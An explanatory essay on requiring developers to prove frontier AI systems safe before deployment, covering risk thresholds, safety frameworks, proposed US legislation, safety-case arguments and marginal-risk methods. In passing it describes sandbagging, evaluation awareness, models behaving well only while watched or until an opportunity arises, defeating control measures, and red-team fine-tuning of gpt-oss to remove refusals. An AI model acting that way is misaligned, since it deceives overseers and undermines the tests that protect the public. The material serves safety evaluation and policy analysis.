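# Requiring proof of safety before AI systems are deployed: what would have to be shown, and whether it can be

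## What the requirement asks for

Under a pre-deployment safety requirement, a developer may deploy an AI system only after showing that it is safe enough. In its shortest and strictest wording, the requirement calls for a detailed risk analysis showing that the system brings no new risks and no new dangerous capabilities. A dangerous capability is one that could cause large-scale harm or substantially help someone cause it, such as finding and exploiting software flaws or guiding the making of a biological weapon. Advocates have in mind the most capable general-purpose systems, known as frontier models.

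By late 2026 two leading developers were themselves asking for requirements of this kind. In June Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic, wanted frontier models to be tested and audited as cars, aircraft and drugs are, and wanted government to block or reverse the release of those that fell short, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026). The same month, Anthropic (2026) proposed that developers test for a defined set of catastrophic risks, show how they have reduced them, publish the findings and answer to an agency with power to act. In November Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) listed five principles for legislation, the first of which was a duty to assess risks. OpenAI proposed that developers demonstrate sufficient safeguards before they even build more powerful systems, as reported in Anews' *OpenAI proposes limits on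 superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026).

### Where the idea came from

*Model evaluation for extreme risks* (2023), by Shevlane, Farquhar and colleagues at Google DeepMind, OpenAI, Anthropic and several universities and institutes, supplied much of the vocabulary. It concerns harm on the scale of tens of thousands of lives or hundreds of billions of dollars. It proposes a "deployment risk assessment" before release, to determine whether a model is safe to deploy and which guardrails would make it so. It also lists nine dangerous capabilities to test for, including cyber-offence, deception, weapons acquisition and self-proliferation (a system getting out of its local environment and keeping copies of itself running elsewhere). Its rule of thumb is to treat a model as highly dangerous if its abilities would be enough to cause extreme harm, assuming that someone misused it or that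 it pursued aims its makers never intended. Google DeepMind added in its summary of the paper that a developer would have to demonstrate "an unusually high standard of safety" to deploy such a model.

The UK government published *Emerging processes for frontier AI safety* in October 2023, days before Britain hosted the AI Safety Summit. The document, which imposed no requirements, collected practices that companies had begun to adopt or researchers had proposed: assessing risks before developing and before deploying a model, deciding in advance how much risk is acceptable, committing to particular safeguards at each level of risk, assessing the remaining risk, and preparing to pause if the safeguards are not ready.

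### The steps of a risk analysis

Engineers in other industries manage risk in a standard sequence, which Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management*, divide into planning, identification, analysis, evaluation and mitigation. They define risk as safety standards do, as the probability of a harm together with its severity. They also caution that most existing AI standards predate general-purpose models, so the sequence is better established than its application to AI.

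The following example, including its figures, is invented to show how the requirement would work. A developer sells Model 1, which programmers use to write and repair code. The developer wants to release its successor, Model 2, which does the same work better.

The developer first decides what Model 2 is for, who will use it and how much risk is acceptable. This has to happen before testing, because a developer who sets the acceptable level of risk after seeing the results can always choose one that the model meets. The developer then lists possible harms. Somebody could use Model 2 to break into a bank. Model 2 could leave subtle bugs in the code it writes, or get into a computer system that nobody asked it to touch during an ordinary task. Under the UK guidance, the list should cover every plausible and consequential risk, including severe but unlikely harms.

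For each harm, the developer then describes a threat model, which is a step-by-step account of how the harm could come about. In the bank example, an attacker might open an account, get past Model 2's refusals, have it find a flaw in the bank's software and write a working attack, and escape detection for long enough to take the money. Laying out the steps shows which ones depend on Model 2, and so what to test. Attackers had tools before Model 2 existed, so the developer also considers uplift, which is how much better people do at a harmful task with the system than with what they had before.

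Next the developer tests the abilities the chain depends on. A capability evaluation is a test of whether a system can do a given kind of task. Suppose testers hide a hundred flaws in a body of code, and Model 1 finds 30 while Model 2 finds 45. Those scores mean little unless the testers have tried hard to get the best out of both models, through careful prompting, extra tools and sometimes further training. This effort, called elicitation, can change the results a great deal. Shevlane and colleagues note that GPT-3 had been around for many months before researchers showed that prompting it to reason in steps significantly raised its performance. A model may also recognise that it is being tested (evaluation awareness), and it may score low because it deliberately underperforms (sandbagging).

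If Model 2 had found none of the flaws, the developer might have stopped there and argued that the model was too weak to do the harm even without safeguards (an inability argument). Because it found 45, the argument has to rest on safeguards, which are training the model to refuse attack requests, filtering its inputs and outputs, monitoring accounts, and perhaps checking identity for the most sensitive uses. Suppose that without these safeguards there would be a 6 in 100 chance each year that someone uses Model 2 for a break-in costing $2 billion, and that the safeguards stop three in four such attempts. The risk that remains, called the residual risk, is about 1.5 in 100 a year.

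In the last step, the developer decides whether to release the model, release it to fewer people or with fewer tools, add safeguards and repeat the estimate, or hold it back. The developer may write up the whole process as a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the system is safe enough for a stated use in a stated setting.

### Three readings of "no new risks"

Does Model 2 bring new risks? It depends on what "new" means, and the phrase has at least three readings.

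On the first reading, it means no new kind of harm. Criminals broke into banks through software flaws long before Model 1, so Model 2 passes. But a regulator using this reading would also have to pass a model that made such break-ins a hundred times more common. The verdict also depends on how narrowly the regulator defines a kind of harm. Theft by computer intrusion with no human guiding the steps may count as new, even though theft by computer intrusion is old.

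The second reading is no increase in expected harm. Expected harm is a sum over all the ways things could go wrong, each one's probability $p_i$ multiplied by its cost $c_i$:

$$E = \sum_i p_i \times c_i$$

Say Model 1, with its own safeguards, carries a 1 in 100 yearly chance of the $2 billion break-in. That is an expected loss of $20 million a year. Model 2, at 1.5 in 100, comes to $30 million, so it fails. But Model 2 also repairs software better than Model 1 did. If its extra repairs head off $15 million a year in losses from other attacks, total expected harm falls by $5 million and the model passes. Everything now turns on whether the regulator counts benefits, and on a figure for prevented attacks that nobody can measure well. (The UK guidance does suggest that risk assessments take a model's potential benefits into account.)

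The third reading requires that risk not exceed a fixed threshold. Suppose the regulator prohibits any model that would leave the yearly chance of a break-in on this scale above 2 in 100. Model 2 passes with its safeguards, at 1.5 in 100, but would fail without them, at 6 in 100. Risk may rise from one model to the next, as it does here, as long as it does not exceed the threshold.

Taken literally, "no new risks" is stricter than all three. Any added chance of any harm would rule a model out, whatever its benefits. Model 2 would fail because the skill that helps owners find and patch flaws in their software also helps intruders find them. The same problem arises outside programming. A model that explains chemistry better does so for everyone, including people who would misuse it. Long-horizon planning, which any assistant needs for a job lasting more than a few minutes, is on Shevlane and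 colleagues' list of dangerous capabilities. A regulator who applied the literal wording would approve almost no models except those that were no better than the old ones.

This is why most advocates who spell out the requirement ask for risk below a threshold. *Affirmative safety* (2024), a paper on the idea, calls for developers to make a proactive case that their activities keep risks "below acceptable thresholds". Amodei concedes that "we can never reduce risks to precisely zero" and aims to make them very small. OpenAI acknowledges at the start of its safety policy, the *Preparedness Framework* (2025), that highly capable systems "also bring new risks", so those systems would fail the requirement if it were read literally.

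The UK guidance mentions another standard, familiar from British industrial safety, under which a risk is acceptable only once it is "as low as reasonably practicable". This means roughly that reducing the risk further would cost far more than it was worth. A developer can meet this standard and still leave a large risk if reducing it would be expensive.

### Capabilities, risks and tendencies

"No new dangerous capabilities" is ambiguous in the same way. It can mean that the new model has no dangerous ability that the old one lacked entirely. Model 2 passes this test, since Model 1 could already find flaws. It can also mean that the new model is no better at anything dangerous, which Model 2 clearly fails, with 45 against Model 1's 30. Or it can mean that no ability exceeds a capability threshold, a level set in advance at which stronger safeguards or a halt become mandatory.

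A ban on capabilities is in one respect stricter than a ban on risks, because safeguards do not count towards meeting it. Model 2 finds 45 flaws in a hundred however closely the developer watches the accounts. But a model with no remarkable ability could satisfy a capability ban and still do a lot of damage if enough people rely on it for the wrong job. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative (2025), reporting on a meeting about risk tiers, favoured numerical risk models because the public can learn from them what risk a system poses, whereas a capability test shows only that a harmful ability exists.

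What a system can do (its capability) also differs from what it is inclined to do (its tendency, or propensity). Shevlane and colleagues assign capability to dangerous-capability evaluations and propensity to alignment evaluations. When the bank robber uses Model 2, capability matters most, because he supplies the intent and the model's inclination to refuse is one more safeguard for him to get around. Both matter when Model 2 enters someone else's system unasked. A developer could show convincingly that a model has no *new* dangerous capability without showing whether it is more inclined than its predecessor to use the old ones.

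### How companies set their thresholds

The closest existing practice to this requirement is the frontier safety framework, a published document in which a developer commits to testing its models for certain abilities and acting on the results. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* credits METR, a research organisation that tests AI systems, with first proposing such policies. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) compared the twelve frameworks that existed at the time. Nine set capability thresholds, nine gave conditions for halting deployment, and eight gave conditions for halting development.

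The mechanism is an if-then rule. If tests show that a model has reached a certain threshold, safeguards have to follow, and where a framework includes a halting condition, work stops if the safeguards are missing. Google DeepMind, for instance, sets its thresholds by identifying the main paths by which a model could lead to severe harm, then the smallest set of abilities a model would need to do so. The UK guidance recommends wording thresholds as specific, testable observations, so that different observers with the same information would agree on whether a model had crossed one. It also suggests a lower "buffer" threshold to warn the developer before a model reaches the main one.

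OpenAI has two capability levels, which fit the readings of "new" fairly well. *Updating our Preparedness Framework* describes High capabilities as ones that could amplify existing pathways to severe harm, and Critical capabilities as ones that could open unprecedented pathways. At High, OpenAI's policy as METR quotes it requires safeguards before deployment and appropriate security during development. At Critical, it also requires safeguards during development, whether or not OpenAI plans a release. Neither level is a prohibition. In September 2026, OpenAI announced in *Path to Astra* that Astra was its first model to reach Critical, for cybersecurity. OpenAI said that with the right tools and access, Astra could find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and develop ways to exploit them without a person guiding each step. This is a very clear case of a new dangerous capability, and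 under the framework it led to stronger safeguards for release.

OpenAI considers novelty earlier, when it decides which risks to track. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI updates risk framework to assess advanced AI capabilities*, the company tracks a risk only if it is plausible, measurable, severe, novel, and either immediate or irreversible.

Thresholds for weapons usually refer to uplift, and uplift needs a baseline. For biological and chemical weapons, OpenAI's High level compares what a novice can do with the model to what the same novice could do with the tools available in 2021. Google DeepMind compares with a world without generative AI. Both baselines stay put, so small gains over several generations of models add up until they cross the line. Measured against last year's model instead, each gain might look negligible. (The risk that a system adds to what existing systems and tools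 already pose is its marginal risk.)

These frameworks may not give much assurance. *How to Say No to the Next AI Release* (Newman, Raman and colleagues, 2025) points out that the thresholds have largely come from the companies that must obey them. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) scored the same twelve companies and found wide discretion and hardly any independent oversight. The median score for having a dedicated executive risk officer was 0%, and seven of the twelve scored 0% on involving internal audit. Companies can also rewrite their frameworks. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reported that OpenAI began doing so in August 2026, after Astra came near the Critical threshold. A legal requirement would at least take away a company's power to change its own thresholds.

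### Who must prove it, and how firmly

The evidence about frontier models is unclear most of the time, so a rule needs more than a threshold. It must also set the burden of proof, which is whether the developer or the regulator has to make the case, and the standard of proof, which is how strong that case must be.

The estimate of 1.5 in 100 for Model 2 was a best guess, and the analysts might be 80% confident that the true figure is under the limit of 2 in 100. If the developer carries the burden of proof, Model 2 can be released under a "more likely than not" standard but not under one that requires 95% confidence. If the regulator must instead prove that the risk is over the limit, Model 2 can be released under either standard, because the analysts see only a 20% chance that it is.

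*Affirmative safety* clearly puts the burden of proof on the developer. Who would bear it under Amodei's proposal is less clear. As summarized in Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026), the proposal would require risk assessments from developers and let the authorities, following a clear procedure, block a model that posed unacceptable risks to society. The power to block seems to put the burden more on the government, though a statute could be drafted to put it on either side.

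### Inside the company and outside it

"Deployment" includes internal use as well as public release. The UK guidance distinguishes small-scale deployment, such as use by the developer's own staff, large-scale release to the public, and irreversible steps, such as publishing a model for anyone to download. Shevlane and colleagues had already suggested that internal use, notably by a company's own programmers, might require testing beforehand. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) describes a safety review before a model moves from research to internal deployment, and another before external deployment.

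The risks differ at each stage. If released to the public, Model 2 would have many users, some of them criminals. Inside the company it has a few hundred users, all known by name, so the bank robber is no longer a concern. But these users may give it access to the company's code and servers, where it could leave a subtle bug that ends up in Model 3. The UK guidance also warns that merely possessing some models may be dangerous, because someone could steal them. According to Mynavi News, Amodei would have developers assess risk at general release, at the start of internal use, and when they begin to train a new frontier model. A rule about deployment, even broadly defined, covers only the first two.

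## The case for making developers prove safety before release

Advocates of a strict requirement want developers to make a convincing case that a frontier model is safe before releasing it. *Affirmative safety*, which sets out this position at length, proposes that regulators choose the categories of risk and set a limit for each. Developers would then have to show that they were under every limit.

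### Why the developer should carry the burden

One argument for requiring proof of safety is that it gives developers a reason to keep testing. In the invented example of Model 2, a programming model, analysts were 80% confident that its risk was under the limit. Two more months of testing might raise that confidence to 95%, or might show that the risk is over the limit. If the government has to prove danger, the developer can release Model 2 today and has little reason to pay for tests that might bring bad news. If the developer has to prove safety at 95% confidence, it can release Model 2 only if those tests raise confidence to that level.

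The developer has the model, the training records and the staff who understand both, while a regulator mostly sees what the company hands over. A regulator that had to prove a system was dangerous would depend on evidence from the company opposing it.

Mistakes in the two directions also have different costs. If a regulator wrongly holds a model back, the developer can release it a few months later. If the developer wrongly releases it, nobody may be able to take it back, particularly once people have downloaded their own copies. (Delay isn't free either. People who would have used the model to repair software or find a drug have to wait.)

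*Affirmative safety* adds that ignorance is itself a source of risk, and quotes the physicist Richard Feynman on the loss of the space shuttle Challenger in 1986. On earlier flights, hot gas had unexpectedly eroded the seals in the shuttle's booster rockets, but those flights had returned safely. Feynman argued that the erosion should have worried NASA however many flights had survived it, because nobody fully understood it. On this view, a developer has to explain a model's strange behaviour in testing before releasing the model, even if the behaviour caused no harm.

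Taken to its limit, this argument would stop every frontier model, since nobody fully understands how any of them works. *Affirmative safety* acknowledges that, by 2024, research into models' inner workings had not produced findings that could meaningfully strengthen a safety argument, so it asks for risk below a numerical limit instead of full understanding. Its example limits are strict: 1 in 100,000 for a major security disaster from AI-enabled biological weapons or cyberattacks, 1 in 10,000 for misinformation that threatens democratic institutions, and 1 in 1,000 for an economic shock that society hasn't prepared for. The paper doesn't give a time period for these limits. If the cyber limit were yearly, and a $2 billion bank theft counted as a major security disaster, Model 2's risk would be 1,500 times the limit.

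The paper would let developers draw on evidence about how the model behaves, what happens inside it, how it was trained, and how well the developer handles security and emergencies. In one concrete test it suggests, testers prepare a hundred models, having trained an undisclosed number of them to follow instructions only when somebody seems to be watching. All hundred give identical answers on the chosen inputs, so the developer has to identify the deceptive ones by looking inside them. A developer that can't do this has weak grounds for claiming that its own model's good behaviour is genuine.

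### Reactors, aircraft and medicines

Developers in other dangerous industries already have to prove safety first. In the United States, a reactor designer must show that the core would be damaged less often than once in 10,000 years, and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission aims to keep the risk of death from reactor accidents below 0.1% of certain other risks to Americans. Engineers estimate these risks by combining the known failure rates of pumps, valves and power supplies.

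In aviation, the tolerable probability of an event falls as its consequences get worse. The International Civil Aviation Organization sorts risks into five levels of likelihood and five of severity. For large airliners, certification rules allow a failure that would destroy the aircraft only if it is extremely improbable, which in practice means about once in a billion flight hours. *Safety Cases* (Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues, 2024) recommends the same principle for AI, with lower probabilities required for more severe outcomes.

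Drug regulation is the closest parallel for the burden of proof. In 1938, after a medicine called Elixir Sulfanilamide had killed about a hundred people, Congress required manufacturers to submit evidence of safety before selling a new drug. They could begin sales if the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) raised no objection within 60 days. Since Congress changed the law in 1962, manufacturers have had to wait for FDA approval, and to prove that a new drug works as well as that it is safe. An AI law could follow either version. The choice would matter a great deal if the agency had too few staff, because a backlog would let products go on sale unexamined under the 1938 rule but delay their release under the 1962 rule.

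These comparisons show who should have to prove safety better than they show how anyone could prove it. Nobody has a table of failure rates for the parts of a neural network, and attackers will look for inputs that the testers never tried. Advocates can reply that controlled drug trials became routine largely because the 1962 law required them. I think that is a fair point about what regulation can do, but statisticians knew how to run such trials well before 1962.

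 No equally settled method is waiting for AI regulators to adopt.

### Who is asking for it, and how firmly

The strictest proposals come from advocacy groups. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Threat Prevention Act*, published on 4 December 2026, would require independent safety testing before anyone uses or deploys a dangerous system, and would ban the most dangerous systems. In 2024 the institute had asked the Senate for licensing that would require developers to prove a system suitable for release. Under an earlier, more detailed model law from the Center for AI Policy, independent auditors would certify that a system's safeguards were sufficient, and a new federal office would review the audits and could demand more safeguards before issuing a deployment permit.

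Amodei has moved towards this position. In October 2025 Biometric Update described him as urging Congress to make developers disclose testing methods and publish plans for reducing risk before release. By June 2026 he wanted the government to be able to block a release, and Anthropic followed with a draft bill in October. Demis Hassabis, who leads Google DeepMind, proposed in July 2026 that a standards body review frontier models up to 30 days before release. The FDA, by comparison, aims to review an ordinary new drug in about ten months. A reviewer could check a developer's safety argument in 30 days but would struggle to build an independent one.

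OpenAI asks for less. On 9 September its chief global affairs officer, Lehane (2026), called in *The AI policy window is open. We need to act* for mandatory national rules based on what systems can do, with common testing and independent assessment. The rules would cover only the few laboratories building the most capable systems. These developers would have to monitor their models for misaligned behaviour (behaviour that violates human intentions or set boundaries) and show that effective safeguards were in place. Lehane did not ask for a licence or government approval before release, but wrote that OpenAI would itself slow or stop work on systems it could not sufficiently safeguard.

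### The bills in Congress

The main federal bill is the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), which Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, introduced on 23 July as H.R. 9925. Its sponsors include Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat. LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) lists three sponsors from each party and shows that the House sent the bill to two committees the day it was introduced.

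Its requirements grow with the size of the company. Any developer of a frontier model would have to publish a report on the model, including its assessments of catastrophic risk, before or at the time of deployment. Larger developers would also need a yearly audit, which, according to the policy publication Policy Gradients, covers only whether the company follows its own safety framework. For companies with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years, a government-licensed outside body, called an independent verification organization, would report at least every six months on whether their precautions are adequate. Each violation could bring a penalty of up to $1 million a day, according to a summary from the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan (2026).

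None of this requires developers to prove safety before release. A developer could publish its report and its model on the same day, and the outside body assesses the company on a regular schedule but does not have to approve each model. To suspend a model, the Secretary of Commerce would have to find in writing that it posed an "imminent catastrophic risk". The Secretary could do this before or after release, but the burden of proof would be on the government.

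The bill also sets no fixed limit on risk. It treats precautions as adequate if a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, given how likely and how large each is. Model 2's expected losses from bank break-ins are $30 million a year. If programmers got more than that in value from it each year, as they easily might from a popular coding model, it would probably pass. *Affirmative safety* would have the regulator set a ceiling on risk, and a model over the ceiling would fail even if it sold very well.

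According to a Politico report cited in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026), Trahan was rewriting the bill and might go ahead without Obernolte, who had not agreed to the changes. Her version would expand safety incident reporting and override only state laws weaker than the federal one. It would also add disclosure and audit duties for AI systems that help build new models with little human involvement. If the bill does not pass before the current Congress ends in early January 2027, it will have to be reintroduced.

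The AI Threat Prevention Act is at an earlier stage. The Future of Life Institute named no congressional sponsor and gave no bill number when it published the proposal, which suggests that nobody had yet introduced it.

Democrats will control both chambers in January, with at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate according to Lau and colleagues, but that is well short of the two-thirds needed to override a veto. President Trump seems to oppose such regulation. WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026) quotes him asking in September when industry leaders had ever sought regulation that would drive them "into oblivion and bankruptcy".

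### What the written proof would contain

If a law required proof of safety, the developer would probably submit it as a safety case, a format six British industries already use. Clymer and colleagues break the work of making one for an AI system into six steps.

The developer first describes the deployment setting and everything it wants to deploy, including the supporting software and the people who review flagged outputs. It then replaces the vague claim that the system won't cause a catastrophe with claims that specific outcomes won't occur, such as "nobody steals $2 billion from a bank with Model 2's help". Next it defends its assumptions about the setting, for instance that thieves can't copy the model and that business customers will obey the terms of service. Because a deployment may involve millions of running copies, the developer divides it into smaller units, such as one copy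 of the model and the filter that checks its output. It argues that no unit is likely to cause one of the specified outcomes alone, then that the units are unlikely to cause one by interacting.

A diagram shows which claims support which. The developer can attach a probability to each claim and combine the probabilities into an overall estimate. Clymer and colleagues give 0.1% as an example of an acceptable chance of catastrophe over the deployment window, the period the safety case covers. When the window closes, the developer needs a new assessment, much as companies in other industries have to renew their certificates. Clymer and colleagues also note that a developer could adapt the framework to decide whether to continue training.

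### The inability argument, premise by premise

The simplest safety case is the inability argument. *Safety case template for frontier AI* (2024), by Goemans, Buhl and colleagues, works out this argument for cyberattacks. It starts from the claim that a model lacks the abilities that would create unacceptable cyber risk, then divides that claim into narrower ones until each rests on a test result. The paper presents the template as a proof of concept.

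Suppose the developer of Model 2 also makes a small, cheap version called Mini and wants to show that Mini couldn't help anyone rob a bank. Clymer and colleagues base this kind of argument on six premises.

1. A red team, which is a group of testers playing the attacker, has worked out how users or the system itself could cause the harm if nothing restricted them. The team has to assume, for instance, that anyone can download Mini. It might describe a novice who has Mini run the entire break-in, and a skilled criminal who uses Mini only to find flaws faster. In the cyber template these descriptions are the risk models.

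2. The red team has designed proxy tasks, which are safe stand-ins for steps in the attack. A system that can't do the proxy task must also be unable to do the real step, so the proxy should be the easier of the two. Finding a common type of flaw in a small program could stand in for finding an unknown flaw in a bank's software. A proxy harder than the real attack would be useless, because Mini could fail it and still help rob the bank.

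3. The system fails the proxy tasks even after testers have trained it to do them, for example on worked solutions by human experts. The cyber template also has testers specify the conditions of each test, which would include such things as the tools available to Mini. Results are rarely zero. If Mini finds 2 of the 100 hidden flaws, the developer has to explain why that counts as failure, and the explanation is more believable if the developer chose the cut-off beforehand.

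4. The extra training reliably brings out what the system can do. Otherwise Mini's low score might reflect only the testers' lack of skill, or a model that recognised the test and held back. Clymer and colleagues regard training on expert demonstrations as the best available method. A model that still fails afterwards probably can't do the task, at least by the methods that the experts demonstrated. Failure after reinforcement learning, in which the model tries things and gets rewards for success, is weaker evidence, since a model that never stumbles on a success has nothing to learn from.

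5. The system will remain unable to do the tasks throughout the deployment window. Users will connect Mini to new tools and the developer will update it, so this premise is a forecast.

6. The red team is roughly as good at finding ways to cause harm as the users and the system will be. Clymer and colleagues single this premise out as hard to justify. People improve models with scaffolding, which is software that lets a model use tools, check its work and try again, and a small team is unlikely to find the best scaffolding before thousands of users do. The developer could argue that better scaffolding won't help Mini enough to matter, or promise to watch for improvements and repeat the assessment.

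If Mini could help rob a bank, it would pass the proxy tasks, and it doesn't pass them, so it can't help rob a bank. The logic is sound, so all the uncertainty is in the premises, and it accumulates. If a regulator is 95% sure of each of the six premises, and the doubts are independent, the chance that all six hold is $0.95^6$, or about 74%. A false premise wouldn't necessarily make Mini dangerous, so 74% is the minimum confidence in the conclusion. But a regulator who wanted 95% confidence from this argument alone would need to be about 99% sure of each premise.

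### Once the system is capable enough

Model 2 found too many of the hidden flaws for its developer to use the inability argument, and more careful testing would only raise its score. OpenAI can't use that argument for Astra either, because Astra is rated Critical for cybersecurity. For models like these, the developer has to argue that something prevents the harm.

Clymer and colleagues call the next type of case a control argument. It has the same structure, but the red team attacks the system with its safeguards in place, and assumes that malicious users, and the model itself if it is untrustworthy, will use the best strategy available to them. Against Model 2, testers might split an attack into harmless-looking questions or spread the questions over many accounts. Model 2's safeguards stop three in four break-in attempts. To get the yearly chance of a break-in from 6 in 100 to 1 in 1,000,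 they would have to stop 59 in 60.

A control argument also depends on the setting in ways that an inability argument doesn't. If someone steals Model 2 and runs it on a private computer, the filters and account monitoring are gone. A developer could therefore have a good case for offering Model 2 through its own website but none for publishing the model.

As systems get stronger still, they may be able to defeat the controls. The developer then has to argue that they will behave well even though they could do harm, which Clymer and colleagues call a trustworthiness argument. Testers can show that a model behaved well in the situations they tried, but users may collectively put more effort into breaking it than the testers did, and a rare input that never came up in testing may come up in use. The model might also be behaving well only until it has a good opportunity not to. Clymer and colleagues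 expect that ruling this out will take fundamental research advances, and they suggest that people may eventually have to rely on the judgement of AI advisers that they have independent reasons to trust.

"Safety Cases: How to Justify the Safety of Advanced AI Systems" rates sixteen arguments on how soon a developer could make them, how much confidence they could give, and whether they would still work for very powerful systems. None got full marks on all three. So as systems become more powerful, proof of safety gets harder to produce and more depends on it. Advocates of the requirement can accept this, since a developer that can't make the case doesn't get to release the model. It is less clear whether governments would enforce the requirement when that meant holding back a valuable product.

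### Paperwork and confirmation bias

In 2005 BAE Systems finished a safety case for the Nimrod, a surveillance aircraft it manufactured for the Royal Air Force. On 2 September 2006 a Nimrod caught fire over Afghanistan shortly after refuelling in flight, and all 14 people on board died. The fire probably started when leaked fuel met a hot air duct. Charles Haddon-Cave, the lawyer who led the official inquiry, found in the *Nimrod Review* (2009) that the safety case was full of errors and had missed the danger that destroyed the aircraft. The people preparing it had assumed that the Nimrod must be safe because it had flown for more than thirty years, so they treated the work as paperwork.

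In *The Use of Safety Cases in Certification and Regulation* (2011), Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at MIT, argued that safety cases encourage confirmation bias, because people whose job is to show that a system is safe will look for evidence that it is and discount the rest. In older methods of hazard analysis, engineers instead look for ways the system could fail. She also complained that most writing on safety cases explained how to prepare them and offered little data on whether they worked.

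Her criticism applies fairly strongly to Mini. The developer's own staff would choose the attack routes, the proxy tasks and the score that counts as failure, and each choice leaves room for optimism. They would also make these choices with a release date approaching.

Defenders of safety cases can point out that Haddon-Cave wanted to improve them rather than abolish them. He concluded that a careful one would have caught the fire risk and prevented the accident. He wanted shorter documents that concentrated on the main dangers, and suggested calling them "risk cases" so that nobody would start by assuming safety. Clymer and colleagues use the same term for a separate document arguing that the system is dangerous, which they recommend regulators review alongside the developer's safety case. Auditors would keep checking the safety case after release and withdraw certification if new evidence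 undermined it. Their proposal answers Leveson's main complaint fairly well, because it gives somebody the job of looking for failure.

Reviewing a safety case works only if the reviewer is independent and has enough access to find problems. The Nimrod's safety case had an independent adviser, the defence company QinetiQ, which approved the work without examining it properly. The FRONTIER Act includes some protection against this. Its verification organizations would have to demonstrate independence from the AI industry, would get access to unredacted records and to staff, and could lose their licences if models they had verified turned out to be inadequately protected. But each developer would hire its own verifier, and the victims of a catastrophe could sue that verifier only for death or serious injury caused by willful misconduct.

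## The case for comparing each system with those already available

Some researchers object to a fixed limit on risk because harms that were already possible can count against a new system. They would judge a release only by its marginal risk, which is the risk it adds.

Suppose the regulator in the Model 2 example lowers its limit on bank break-ins from 2 in 100 a year to 1 in 100. Model 2, at 1.5 in 100, now fails. But Model 1, at 1 in 100, stays on sale, and a thief who can't get Model 2 will probably use Model 1 instead. If so, the ban removes only half a percentage point of risk, and programmers lose the benefits of Model 2.

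*Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* (Williams, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025) argues that comparisons are also easier to make than absolute estimates, because catastrophes are rare and depend heavily on circumstances. Nobody can observe the yearly chance of a $2 billion theft, but testers can give two models the same hundred hidden flaws to find and count how many each one finds. *MARIA* (Chen, Ma and colleagues, 2025) proposes comparing an AI system with the process it would replace when nobody has the right answers to check either against, for instance because the outcomes come too late. European transport regulation similarly requires a new system to be no more dangerous than the existing state of the art.

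### Working out what a system adds

*On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues, 2024) sets out a six-step method for estimating marginal risk. The paper is about open models, whose weights (the numbers a model learns in training) anyone can download. Whether to allow such releases was already hotly debated, because the developer of an open model can't watch how people use it or take it back.

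One of their two worked examples is sexually explicit images of real people, altered without their consent. The analyst first describes the threat, including who would carry it out, in this case mostly individuals and online groups targeting public figures or people they know. The second step is to establish the existing risk. People had made such images in Photoshop for years, and a bot on the messaging service Telegram had produced more than 100,000 using older machine learning. The third step is to list existing defences, which were weak because the software ran on ordinary computers, though online platforms could take the images down.

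The analyst does not estimate what open models add until the fourth step. In this case they add a lot, because users can adapt a model to depict a particular person, and non-experts find the adapted model much easier to use than Photoshop. In the fifth step the analyst considers how defences could improve. Stopping the spread of the models was hopeless, since some ran on a phone, but authorities could pursue people who distributed versions made for this purpose. In the last step the analyst states the uncertainties and assumptions. Kapoor and colleagues concluded that open models posed considerable marginal risk.

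Kapoor and colleagues reached the opposite conclusion about finding software flaws. Attackers had long had automated tools for this, defenders could run the same tools first, and the researchers knew of no evidence that criminals had successfully used open models for it. They assumed that defenders would keep better access to the best tools, and that the balance between attack and defence wouldn't change dramatically as models improved. Two and a half years later OpenAI rated Astra Critical for cybersecurity, so an analyst would now have to recheck both assumptions.

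Kapoor and colleagues also assessed seven earlier studies of misuse and found the risk analysis incomplete in six. For example, a study might show that a model gives accurate information about dangerous pathogens, but not that this information was hard to find online. Even if correct, such a study isn't evidence of added risk. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026), published in November, criticizes most evaluations for still not comparing models systematically with existing tools.

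Kapoor and colleagues acknowledge that the method doesn't weigh a model's benefits against its marginal risk and can't account for risks that nobody has thought of. They also left out scenarios in which AI systems escape human control, which fit the method badly anyway. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) starts from the risk without language models, estimated largely from historical rates, but notes that loss of control has no such baseline. There is no risk of losing control of AI systems without AI, so all of that risk is added.

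### OpenAI's tests of gpt-oss

OpenAI used both an absolute and a marginal test in August 2025, when it released two open-weight models called gpt-oss. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) reports that, for the absolute test, the company investigated whether an attacker could train the larger model to reach the company's High threshold in biology and chemistry, or in cybersecurity. For the marginal test, it investigated whether the release would significantly advance what open models could do in biology.

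To answer them, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, took the role of an attacker with technical skill and millions of dollars' worth of computing, but without the means to build such a model from scratch. They rewarded the larger model for complying with harmful requests until it almost never refused. They then trained versions of it on biology problems, with a web browser, and on puzzles from hacking competitions. They compared these versions with three open models (DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking) and with OpenAI's closed model o3, which the company had rated below High.

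In biology, the retrained gpt-oss was generally the most capable of the open models on OpenAI's tests, but it did worse than o3 on all but one of them. On tests run with SecureBio, a non-profit, it did about as well as o3 and 3 to 5 points better than DeepSeek's model with a browser. In cybersecurity, the extra training made little difference, and the model still did worse than o3. On simulated computer networks, every model scored zero unless the testers gave it hints. The researchers also tested gpt-oss without a browser, which made the comparison with the other open models fairer. On most of the biology tests, at least one of those models already matched it or came close.

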